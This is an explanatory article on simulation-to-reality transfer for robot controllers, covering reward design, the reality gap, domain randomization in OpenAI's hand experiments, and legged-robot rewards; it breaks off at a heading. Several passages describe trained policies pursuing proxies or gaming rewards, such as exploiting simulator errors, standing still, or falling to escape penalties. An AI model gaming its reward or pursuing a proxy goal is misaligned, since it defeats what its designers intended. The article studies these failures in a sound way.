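# Simulation-to-Reality Transfer and the Goals of Agents Trained in Simulation

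## Training in a simulator and what changes outside it

Simulation-to-reality transfer, or sim-to-real, is the practice of training a controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Robotics relies on it heavily. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists among its successes walking robots, dexterous robot hands, and drones that beat human champions at racing. Robots are trained in simulation because a physical robot can only practise in real time, breaks things when it fails, and needs somebody to reset the scene after each attempt. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and a simulated fall damages nothing.

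Training in a simulator also leaves open whether the controller will still work in a real room and what it will work towards there. During training, a program scores the controller on simulated quantities, such as the coordinates of a box, a recorded contact, or the points in a game. None of these exists in quite that form outside the program. A robot that drops every box and one that delivers every box to the wrong place both fail their owner, but for different reasons and with different consequences.

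### The training loop

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical task, which OpenAI released for other researchers to use. A simulated arm with seven joints must push a box across a table to a target point. The *state* is the list of numbers that fully describes the simulation at a given instant, including the angles of the joints and the positions and speeds of the arm and the box. The controller receives an *observation*, which here consists of the position and speed of the gripper, the position, rotation and speed of the box, and the target. It returns an *action*, which tells the gripper where to move. The simulator then advances the physics by a twenty-fifth of a second, and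 a line of code computes the *reward*, which is 0 if the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.

The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm slightly changes the network's internal numbers in a way that should increase the reward. For the pushing task, Plappert and colleagues ran about 95,000 attempts of two seconds each, or about 53 hours of simulated movement.

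In the notation of *Echo* (2026), a paper on training robots to act from camera images, the algorithm looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi_\theta(o_t))\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$, $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The most important distinction inside the bracket is between the observation $o_t$, which the policy acts on, and the state $s_t$, which the reward depends on.

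In a simulator, engineers can easily base the reward on information the real robot will not be able to sense, because the program that scores the robot also stores its world. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its simulation toolkit, explains that training code can read and write the simulation state directly, so a reward function can look up the exact position of a box without a camera. Roboticists call such data *privileged information*, which is available during training but not to the finished robot. Engineers often also give it to a critic, a second network that estimates future reward while the policy trains. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the critic receives the true position and orientation of the object and the target, while the policy receives only what the real robot's sensors can supply. The robot can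 run without this information because engineers discard the critic after training.

Agents trained in simulation are normally deployed without the reward function as well as without the simulator. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an ordinary policy no longer needs a reward once it has stopped learning, provided its environment stays the same. This is true even of robots trained in the physical world. Researchers who taught robots to fold clothing or open doors installed thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors in the laboratory to compute the reward, and the trained robots could work without this equipment. It is therefore misleading to say that a deployed robot "maximizes reward", since usually nobody is computing one.

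Some controllers still use reward information after training. Some plan afresh at every step by predicting reward, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that these suffer when the reward depended on data that only the simulator has. Vamplew and Foale study controllers with several objectives, whose best next move depends on what they have already earned. In their example, an agent collects two kinds of points, and its result is the smaller of the two totals. The first step yields 4 points of a random kind, and the second yields 4 points of whichever kind the agent chooses. An agent that keeps a running tally always ends with 4 of each. Without the tally it has to guess, so it gets 0 in half its episodes and averages 2.

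### Intention, reward code and learned goal

In everyday talk, people use "the goal" of such a system to mean three different things. The first is the designer's intention, for instance that lorries leave with the right boxes on board. The second is the reward code, a few lines that return a number when certain variables take certain values. The third is the *learned goal*, the outcome that the trained agent's behaviour competently brings about. Nobody writes the learned goal down, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent does, preferably in more than one situation.

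According to Analytics India Magazine, a team at DeepMind drew much the same division, between an ideal specification ("wishes"), a design specification ("blueprint") and a revealed specification ("behaviour"), and illustrated the trouble with King Midas, who asked for the wrong thing and got it. His story is about a mismatch between wishes and blueprint. Simulation adds a difficulty that careful wording cannot remove. Even if the reward code captures the intention perfectly in every situation the simulator can produce, only the network trained with it is used outside the simulator. The code therefore does not guarantee that the network's behaviour will match the intention in situations the simulator never produced.

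### What changes at the exit

The *reality gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy performs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort these differences. It divides one step of interaction into five parts, each of which can change by itself: the state in which an episode begins, the observation that a state produces, the execution of the policy on its hardware, the response of the world to an action, and the reward. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues gives physical details of these differences.

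Observations change because simulated sensors lack many of the errors of real ones. Many simulators leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, and they add the same simple random noise everywhere, whereas a real depth camera's errors vary with surface and distance. The *dynamics*, or how the world responds to actions, change because simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and reduce contact between surfaces to a few points. A less obvious cause is the battery, whose voltage drops under load, weakening the motors so that a fast movement that worked in simulation falls short.

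Simulation and reality also differ in actuation, the path from command to movement. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways the robot's builders cannot inspect. Wibowo and colleagues classify noise that enters after the policy has chosen its action as a change of dynamics, and rounding the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip as a change in how the policy runs.

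Starting states also change. A simulator can start each attempt with an object at an exact position and speed, which nobody can do on a warehouse floor, so the real robot may start in situations that were rare or absent in training.

Some of these changes reduce performance more than others. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results for a simulated two-legged runner whose policy was trained without noise. Adding noise to its actions cut its total reward by 34 per cent, from 5,751 to 3,790. Adding noise with the same numerical spread to its observations cut it by 84 per cent, to 901. They caution that noise with the same spread may not disturb actions and observations equally, so the comparison is rough.

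Two changes can also hide each other. In another of their examples, an agent starts on the left of a room 70 per cent of the time. Later it starts there only 30 per cent of the time, but its camera is also mirrored, so the first images still show "left" in 70 per cent of starts and reveal neither change. The agent's own movements can reveal the mirroring, because they now look reversed.

Changing the reward code does not affect a frozen policy's actions, because the code no longer runs, but it does change how those actions are judged. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards, and the rules that end an attempt, may rely on data that nobody can obtain in the real world, such as exact collisions. Whoever judges the robot outside the simulator must therefore decide which physical event counts as the one the code used to detect.

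Aljalbout and colleagues also define a *performance gap*, the difference between the total reward a policy collects in the simulator and the total it collects outside. They argue that this gap matters more than fidelity, since a policy that copes with an inaccurate simulator transfers anyway. The gap is a sensible measure of a policy's usefulness but a much weaker guide to its goals. With a reward of 0 for success and −1 for everything else, an arm that flails at the box and an arm that pushes it smoothly to some other spot earn the same total.

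The survey also mentions policies that do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Such a policy depends on a *simulator feature* (a quantity or regularity of the simulated world) that has no equivalent outside the simulator. Most simulator features have at least one equivalent, and often several.

### A robot in a warehouse

In an invented example, a company wants a robot that carries boxes to its loading bay. Its engineers build a simulated hall and mark out a square zone, 4 to 6 metres east and 10 to 12 metres north of the hall's south-west corner. The reward code reads the box's position from the simulator's state. When both coordinates fall inside those limits, the code returns 1 and the attempt ends. To make the scene look right, the engineers draw a yellow rectangle around the zone, put a low steel platform inside it and model a dock door behind it. The robot has a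 camera, an estimate of its own position and a force sensor in its wrist.

In every training episode, a box at the right coordinates is also in front of the dock door, on the yellow marking and on the platform, and the wrist sensor has just registered the bump of steel. At least four learned goals therefore fit the training equally well: getting the box into the loading zone, getting it to those coordinates, getting it onto the painted marking, and feeling the bump. The training algorithm works from observations, actions and rewards, and all four goals earn the same reward. Which one the policy learns must depend on something else, such as what the network extracts most easily from its sensors, or chance. Researchers use the term *proxy* for a feature that accompanied the reward in training but may not accompany it later.

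All four robots deliver the box to the same place in a real hall that exactly copies the simulated one. Real halls differ from the simulated one, so the robots behave differently from one another.

The robot whose goal is to get the box into the loading zone will carry boxes to the new door if the company moves its loading there. This is the robot the company wanted, and it requires the most from the simulator, because the policy needs to have trained on scenes that contain the features that distinguish a loading bay, such as doors, lorries and waiting pallets, to recognize one.

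The coordinate robot depends on a map. If the installers place the map's origin at the charging dock, 3 metres east of the corner, the robot will stack its boxes neatly on bare floor 3 metres east of the bay every time. Of the four robots, it matches the reward code most literally, but the code doesn't determine where the boxes belong in a real hall. Its coordinates refer to the simulator's axes, and a real hall has no axes until somebody chooses them.

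The marking robot does well until it encounters another yellow rectangle. Many buildings have one in front of the fire exit to keep the space clear, and the robot leaves the boxes there.

The contact robot needs only a bump that feels like steel. If the hall has a weighing scale beside the entrance, the shortest way to get one is to set the box on the scale. What the robot does next is hard to predict, because the simulator ended each training attempt at the moment of success and the policy was never trained on what comes after. It may well lift the box and set it down again.

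Engineers can rule out some of these goals in advance. If they had moved the yellow rectangle at random between episodes, independently of the zone, a policy that pursued the rectangle would have earned less reward, and training would have discouraged it. This is one use of *domain randomization*, which means varying a simulator's properties at random during training. Each variation rules out only the goals that earn less reward under it. In the pushing task of Plappert and colleagues, the target changes between attempts and the policy receives it as three numbers, so memorizing one fixed spot does not work. Two goals still fit the training, getting the box to the target and getting the box's reported position to match the target numbers. If a camera system on a real table misplaced the box by 10 cm, the box would be 10 cm from the target when the numbers matched.

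When a robot leaves its simulator, one of three things can happen. In a *capability failure*, it no longer acts competently towards any goal, for example because its wheels slip on a wet floor or its grip gives way under a box heavier than any in training. In an *intended extension*, it stays competent and its learned goal extends to the *real-world counterpart* the designer had in mind, meaning the physical thing or state that corresponds to the simulated one. In an *unintended extension*, it stays competent but brings about something else, such as a neat stack of boxes in front of the fire exit. Machine-learning researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

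An observer cannot tell from a single misplaced box which of these has happened. Twenty boxes scattered across the hall suggest a capability failure, while twenty stacked on one wrong spot suggest competence. The stack does not identify the robot's goal, however, because a robot that aims for the bay with a faulty map would also miss by the same 3 metres each time. To find out more, the observer has to repaint the rectangle, shift the platform or reset the map, one at a time, and see which change affects where the robot puts the boxes.

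## OpenAI's robot hand and domain randomization

The engineers of the invented warehouse could stop their robot from following a painted rectangle by moving the paint between episodes. Roboticists have varied their simulators at random since the 1990s, but mostly to get controllers that would work at all on a physical machine. The effect on goals is a by-product, and how far it extends depends on what the engineers vary.

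### Minimal simulations

Evolutionary roboticists evolved controllers instead of designing them. A program created a population of random neural networks, scored each one on a task, and replaced poor scorers with mixed and slightly altered copies of good ones. The score, which they called fitness, played the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. They often used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. Evolving controllers on the physical robot was slow, and one group needed 65 hours to produce one that avoided collisions.

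Simulation was faster, but most researchers thought that a controller would transfer only from a carefully built simulator, checked against measurements and with the right amount of noise. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, observed that every simulation leaves out most of the world and gets the rest slightly wrong. He argued that a controller can still transfer if it depends only on the things the simulation models and tolerates errors in how they are modeled.

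He therefore sorted the contents of a simulation by whether they have a basis in reality. The *base set* consists of the interactions between robot and surroundings that the builder has chosen to model, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The *implementation aspects* are everything else the program needs to run. Suppose a builder knows that a certain sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points at a wall. That range has a basis in reality, but the program has to produce a specific number each time. If it always produces 7, that choice is an implementation aspect, and a controller may come to depend on it.

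In Jakobi's recipe, builders vary the implementation aspects so widely that a controller can only score reliably by ignoring them. They vary the base set only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong, so that controllers learn to cope with small errors.

The variation has to happen from one trial to the next. Jakobi had learned this from experiments on the Khepera robot (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, *Noise and The Reality Gap*). When the simulated sensors had more noise than the real ones, the controllers evolved to use it. They scored well in simulation and failed badly on the robot. The noise was random from moment to moment, but it was there in every trial, so a controller could rely on it.

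His main demonstration was a memory task. A Khepera drives down a corridor, passes a light shining from one side, and at a T-junction must turn towards the side the light came from. Jakobi simulated the junction with two separate corridors. After the robot had driven a set distance down the first, the program turned it ninety degrees and put it in the middle of the second. The view ahead and to the sides then matched a real junction, but the robot had solid wall behind it where a real maze has the mouth of the first corridor. Jakobi therefore made the sensors facing that stretch of wall return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. He also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm, the length of the first one, and the side of the light. Had the light always shone from the left, a controller that always turned left would have scored as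 well as one that remembered the light.

The program was about 300 lines long and simulated 17 months of driving in roughly four hours. Jakobi then loaded one evolved network onto a physical Khepera and ran sixty trials in corridors of three widths. The robot did the task satisfactorily in every trial, including those in the narrowest corridor, which was 11 cm wide and outside the range he had simulated.

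In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Jakobi gave any pixel that showed the floor or ceiling a meaningless value, because those surfaces were laborious to model and had nothing to do with the shapes. The evolved controllers steered to the triangle even under lamps that flashed at different rates, where controllers evolved on the physical robot had failed.

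Jakobi identified two difficulties with his method. If the simulation varies too much, no controller that can do the task evolves. He thought the hardest part was spotting the implementation aspects, since many arise unnoticed while the builder is modelling something else.

### Averaging over many simulators

Some twenty years later the idea became standard in reinforcement learning under the name domain randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, credit Tobin and colleagues with popularizing it for images in 2017, and Peng and colleagues for dynamics in 2018. With images, engineers vary colours, lighting and camera positions, in the hope that a real photograph will look like one more variation. With dynamics, they vary masses, friction and delays. The policy then has to maximize an average over simulators:

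$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R\big(s_t, \pi_\theta(o_t)\big)\right]\right]$$

The inner average is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The outer average is over $\lambda$, the list of simulator properties, which the program draws anew from the distribution $P$ at the start of each episode. A single network has to work for every $\lambda$, usually without observing $\lambda$.

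A high average over simulators does not by itself guarantee a good result on one particular robot. According to Rizvi and Tomar, Chen and colleagues derived bounds on the loss and conditions under which randomization can succeed without any real-world samples. A much simplified argument gives an idea of how such a bound works. Suppose there are $M$ simulators, all equally likely, and simulator number $k$ behaves exactly like the real robot. Let $V_i^*$ be the most reward any policy could earn in simulator $i$ and $V_i^\pi$ what the trained policy earns there. If the average shortfall is $\varepsilon$, then

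$$V_k^* - V_k^\pi \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(V_i^* - V_i^\pi\right) = M\varepsilon$$

because no shortfall is negative, so a single one cannot exceed their sum. The guarantee holds only if some simulator in the set matches reality. It weakens as the set grows, unless the policy comes close to the best possible result in each simulator separately, and for that it usually needs memory.

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark on the floor fifty times and earns 1 point for each correct push. The right force is 10 newtons on a slippery floor and 20 on a rough one, but the two floors look alike. A policy without memory has to use the same force on both. If it uses 10 newtons, it earns 50 points on the slippery floor and none on the rough one, an average shortfall of 25. A policy with memory can start with 10 newtons and switch to 20 if the box stops short. It loses no points on the slippery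 floor and one on the rough floor, an average shortfall of half a point.

In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that an image leaves a real object's mass and friction uncertain, while a small push can reveal how it responds to force. OpenAI's engineers gave their policies memory by using an LSTM, a network that carries a set of numbers from step to step. The weights stay fixed after training, but the carried numbers depend on what has happened so far, so the behaviour can change during an episode.

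### Turning a block in the hand

In 2018 OpenAI applied domain randomization to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 tendon-driven joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded, a new target appeared, until it dropped the block.

The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, $r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$. Reaching a target added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20. The per-step rewards add up to the total reduction in angle, so rocking the block back and forth earns almost no reward.

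The policy received the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The critic also received information that the policy did not, such as joint angles and exact speeds. The engineers withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy so that it could not depend on readings that were hard to simulate. Each fingertip sensor measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, and the reading changes with the weather as well as with the grip.

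They then randomized most of what was left. In each episode the program scaled the block's dimensions by up to 5 per cent, its friction by up to 30 per cent, and the masses of block and hand by up to 50 per cent. It tilted gravity a little, delayed the commands and added play to the motors. Sometimes it froze a fingertip marker's reported position, as happens when the real tracking system loses track of a marker. It also nudged the block with small random forces to represent effects the engineers had not modelled.

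To find out which of these mattered, the team trained five policies, each with a different group of variations missing, and ran every policy ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect all five policies equally. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations.

| Varied during training | Median rotations in a row | The ten trials |
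|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| Everything except physical properties | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Everything except the added unmodelled effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Ten trials of one policy per row are enough to distinguish a median of 13 from 0, but not from 8.5, because the trials in each row vary so widely. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the small effect of sensor noise to the precision of their tracking system. When they replaced it with cameras and a neural network that estimated the block's position, leaving out sensor noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

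Randomization increased the simulated practice the policy needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100. Even with randomization, the policy performed worse on the real hand, where it managed a median of 13 rotations, than in simulation, where it managed 50.

The comparison of networks with and without memory fits the argument about memory. In the plain simulator, a network without memory learned the task as well and as quickly as the LSTM. When both were trained with everything randomized, the network without memory reached a median of 3.5 rotations on the real hand, against the LSTM's 13, and often got stuck until time ran out. The team ran these trials at different times on a machine that broke often, so the numbers are less comparable than those in the table. A separate test in simulation supports them, however. After the LSTM had handled the block for five seconds, its memory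 could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

### Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's cube

The OpenAI team had spent months manually tuning the randomization ranges for its 2018 policy. When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran that policy on their modified hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2. They designed a method, *automatic domain randomization*, to find the ranges without manual tuning.

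Training starts in a single simulator, set to the values measured on the physical robot. Each property $i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, which are equal at first. In some episodes, the program fixes a randomly chosen property at one of its limits, draws the others from their current ranges, and counts the policy's successes. Once it has enough counts for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outwards, widening the range. If it is below a low threshold, the limit moves back. In the remaining episodes, the policy trains with every property drawn from its current range. The task therefore gets harder as the policy improves.

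Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the resulting training worlds with a quantity they called entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of properties. Doubling the width of every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by $\log 2$, about 0.69. By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the mass of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

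They first tried the method on the block, again with ten trials per policy. A policy trained with the old hand-tuned ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained with automatic ranges for the same time and with the same computing power averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the hand. The best policy, which trained for far longer, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the hand, where its median was 42. The first two policies scored almost the same in simulation, so those scores did not predict the large difference on the real hand. Their entropies differed by an amount that corresponds to ranges about 1.6 times as wide on average.

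For the Rubik's cube, an existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of moves, and the network only had to make the hand carry them out. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The reward scheme was the same as for the block. A cube with 26 interlocking pieces is hard to simulate, and the team calibrated its physics only roughly, relying on randomization for the rest. Over several months the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

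In the test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a standard competition scramble, which is as hard as undoing one. The full sequence took 43 successful moves. The best policy completed it in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6, with sensors built into the cube measuring the angles of its faces. Using cameras alone, the policy completed none of the ten trials and got halfway in two. A policy trained with manually tuned randomization ranges averaged about two moves.

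The clearest measure of randomization's effect is the vision network's error in estimating the cube's orientation. Without randomization, the error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, it was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones, so the network was slightly less accurate in simulation but accurate enough to use on real images.

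Akkaya and colleagues also looked for signs that the policy learned about its surroundings while it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took the longest, and the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds before settling at roughly 4 seconds. When they erased the network's memory mid-trial, the time jumped and then fell again. When they suddenly changed the simulated physics, the policy slowed down and failed more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had stored about the old physics. With one joint disabled from the start, the policy kept improving over all fifty flips but never matched its performance with an intact hand.

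OpenAI tested the physical hand with disturbances that were not in the simulation. Researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, covered it with a blanket, tied fingers together, and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand still turned and flipped the cube several times under each disturbance, but the researchers did not count successes and failures.

### What random variation does to a learned goal

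These experiments measured competence, but they also contain some evidence about goals. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back without new instructions and then continued with the original move. When the cube slipped, the hand took a new grip and tried again. A policy competently working towards the target configuration would behave this way. Most of the failures were capability failures, in which the hand dropped the cube or was stuck for a long time.

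The hand was unlikely to learn a wrong goal because the target orientations were random. A policy that always turned the block to the same orientation would have earned very little reward. The policy also received the target as a set of numbers, so it did not have to infer the intended goal from the scene.

The ambiguity in the box-pushing task, between an object's true position and its reported one, was still present here. To prepare the policy for inaccurate sensors, the program chose an error at the start of each episode and added it to the block's reported orientation throughout. The error was equally likely to be in either direction, so the policy could do no better than to turn the block until the reported orientation matched the target. The random errors made the policy tolerant of noise but gave it no reason to check whether the reported orientation was accurate.

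Suppose a policy pursues a proxy that earns the full reward in a fraction $p$ of the random worlds and nothing in the others. On average, it earns about $p$ times as much as a policy with the intended goal. Training therefore favours the intended goal strongly if $p$ is 0.2, but only slightly if $p$ is 0.99. If $p$ is exactly 1, both policies earn the same average reward, and further training in the same worlds gives no reason to prefer either. Jakobi's noise was such a case, because it was present in every trial.

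The effect of randomization depends on which aspect of a proxy the engineers vary. In the warehouse, they might randomize the lighting, the weight of the boxes, the friction of the floor and the shade of the yellow marking, but keep the marking around the loading zone in every hall. A policy that aims for the marking would lose no reward. It would learn to find yellow rectangles in poor light and in any shade, and so become better at finding the one in front of the fire exit. Randomizing how a proxy looks therefore makes a policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. Moving the rectangle away from the loading zone would discourage that goal, because reaching the rectangle would no longer reliably earn the reward.

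The steel platform is easier to overlook. The engineers may vary its height and surface in every episode, but as long as it is always inside the zone, nothing in the robot's score will alert them to it. Automatic domain randomization would not help either, since it widens the ranges of listed properties, and the engineers would first have to add "platform outside the zone" to the list. Researchers who train agents on games have tried a similar remedy, adding levels in which the proxy is separated from the reward.

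Engineers can also go too far in breaking the link. If the simulator moved the dock door, the platform, the marking and the zone independently of each other, the robot could not sense where the zone was, and the policy could only guess. Jakobi's controllers similarly failed to evolve when too much of the simulation varied. The engineers have to keep the reward tied to something the robot can sense, which should be what the company means by "loading bay".

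### Random bodies and scarce real-world tests

By 2026, randomization was one technique among several. Aljalbout and colleagues list it alongside simulators that engineers build from real measurements, simplified descriptions of states and actions, and training on a mix of simulated and real data. The tasks they count as transferred to real robots include work with dexterous hands, arranging objects on a table, and assembling parts with two arms.

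Randomization has also spread from the robot's surroundings to the robot itself. Eftekhar, Weihs and colleagues, in *The One RING*, trained a single navigation policy on a million random robot bodies. Each body was an invisible box between 20 and 50 cm wide and up to 1.5 metres tall, with one or two cameras at random positions and angles and a random point around which it turned. The policy had to find an object, such as an apple or a houseplant, in 50,000 simulated houses. It first imitated expert routes and then practised by reinforcement learning. The reward at each step was

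$$r_t = \max\left(0,\ \min \Delta_{0:t-1} - \Delta_t\right) + s_t - \rho$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the straight-line distance to the nearest object of the right kind. The first term pays only for getting closer than ever before in that episode, so wandering off and coming back earns nothing. The term $s_t$ is 10 if the policy issues the action "Done" when it has found the object and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is a charge of 0.01 per step.

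The policy received no description of its body and had to infer it from what its cameras showed as it moved. In the simulations, a low robot went under a table or a bed where a taller one went around. The trained policy ran without further adjustment on two wheeled robots, a four-legged robot, and a person who carried a phone and followed its directions. None of these four had been among the training bodies, although their dimensions fell within the training range. The policy succeeded in 78.9 per cent of real-world attempts on average across the four, and in 72.1 per cent across five simulated robots.

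Eftekhar and colleagues gave every body the same short list of actions, such as moving 20 cm or turning 30 degrees, and separate controllers on each robot turned those actions into movement. The result is good evidence that a policy can cope with a new size and a new view, but it doesn't show whether a policy can cope with a robot that moves in a different way.

Real-world tests remain scarce, and they can be used either to measure the robot or to check a policy trained on wide ranges. Rizvi and Tomar studied this choice with a simulated pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality, and its pendulum had a weight and length hidden from the training program. They varied the number of test runs used to estimate these two values and the width of the random range around the estimate, and repeated each combination ten times.

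Most of the improvement came from measurement. On the pendulum task, where scores nearer zero are better, the policy scored −771 with no test runs and no randomization. Ten test runs improved the score to −344, and forty more made almost no difference. Once any measurements were available, the policy did best with no randomization, and the widest random range was significantly worse at every number of test runs. Without measurements, the policy scored only −749 even when the random range was wide enough to include the true values. Randomization without measurement helped in one case, where the true values were very far from the engineers' first guess.

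This result does not carry over directly to OpenAI's hand. Rizvi and Tomar point out that their training simulator used the right equations and lacked only the values of two parameters, whereas real robots have friction, play and delays that a simple model can't reproduce with any parameter values. They expect wide randomization ranges to be more useful on real robots. The policy they describe also has no recurrent memory, so it could not have narrowed down the pendulum's weight as it swung, but OpenAI's LSTM did narrow down the size of the block. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI calibrated their simulator before randomizing it, and they report that a better model of how the finger joints move together improved performance significantly.

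Randomization is still limited by the choice of properties to vary. It prepares a policy for differences in those properties, and for other differences only so far as they resemble these. The rubber glove and the blanket show that the resemblance can be fairly loose. But when Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the block with a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized any of the properties that govern rolling. The block also sometimes caught on a screw hole in the real hand, and the policy had not been trained to free it because the simulated hand had no screw holes.

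## Walking robots and a fusion reactor, rewarded on quantities they cannot measure

When OpenAI's robot hand turned the Rubik's cube, sensors inside the cube measured the same angles that the reward had used in simulation. A robot crossing a muddy field has no sensor that measures its speed directly. In the simulator, its speed is a stored number that the reward code reads. In the field, an onboard program estimates the speed from joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses turning and acceleration. The policy is therefore rewarded for the robot's exact speed in training but has to rely on an estimate of it in the field.

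### Rewards for walking

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg with twelve motorized joints. A joystick operator or a navigation program commands its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained ANYmal for rough ground. Their command contains only a direction to walk in and a direction to turn, because it is often unclear which speeds are feasible on difficult terrain. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), used the A1, a cheaper robot of about 12 kg. They gave it no command and rewarded it for moving forward.

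In all three projects, the reward was a weighted sum of many terms, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | ANYmal, 2019 (8 terms) | ANYmal, 2020 (7 terms) | A1, 2021 (10 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Match the commanded speed | Move in the commanded direction, with the full score from 0.6 m/s | Move forward, with the full score from 0.35 m/s |
| Turning | Match the commanded turning rate | Turn in the commanded direction, with the full score from 0.6 radians per second | Penalty for turning or drifting sideways |
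| Keeping the body steady | Penalty for tilting | Bonus for little sideways drift, rolling or pitching | Penalties for tilting and for moving up or down |
| Placing the feet | Penalties for swinging a foot at the wrong height and for slipping | Bonus for lifting feet clear of the ground around them; penalty when other parts of the robot hit the ground | Penalties for slipping and for sudden changes in the force on the feet |
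| Saving energy and hardware | Penalties for torque, joint speed and abrupt changes of torque | Penalties for torque and for jerky foot movements | Penalties for mechanical work, joint speed, large commands and abrupt changes of torque |

The main term in Lee and colleagues' reward depends on $v$, the robot's speed in the commanded direction in metres per second:

$$r = \exp\left(-2\,(v - 0.6)^2\right) \quad \text{if } v < 0.6, \qquad r = 1 \quad \text{if } v \ge 0.6$$

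A robot that stands still already earns 0.49 from this term, and one that walks at 0.3 metres per second earns 0.84.

Penalties for effort make standing still more attractive. When Kumar and colleagues applied all their penalties at full strength from the start, the policy learned to stay in place, because moving the joints reduced its reward. They solved this by starting with very small penalties and increasing them during training. Hwangbo and colleagues did the same, multiplying the penalties by a factor that began at 0.3 and rose towards 1. They also capped the penalty for errors in speed. Without a cap, an untrained robot would get more reward by falling over at once, because a fall ends the attempt and stops the penalties.

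The motors were the hardest part to simulate. Each of ANYmal's joints has an electric motor that acts through gears and a spring, and the control software adds delays. Hwangbo and colleagues moved the real robot's legs in varied patterns for less than four minutes, which gave them more than a million samples from the twelve joints. They trained a small network on these samples to predict the torque each joint actually produces, and built it into the simulator. For comparison, they trained one policy with ideal motors and another with a physics-based motor model they had tuned by hand for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take one step without falling.

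The policy trained with the learned motor model followed random joystick commands while the robot was pushed several times, and ran for five minutes without a failure. In forward running, its average speed was 2.2 per cent off the command, an error 1.1 percentage points larger than in simulation. In a test with a new random command every two seconds, its average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller. It had also learned to follow commands slightly beyond its training range. Forward commands in training never exceeded 1 metre per second, but the robot reliably reached 1.2 when commanded to run at 1.23.

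### A teacher with simulator data and a student without

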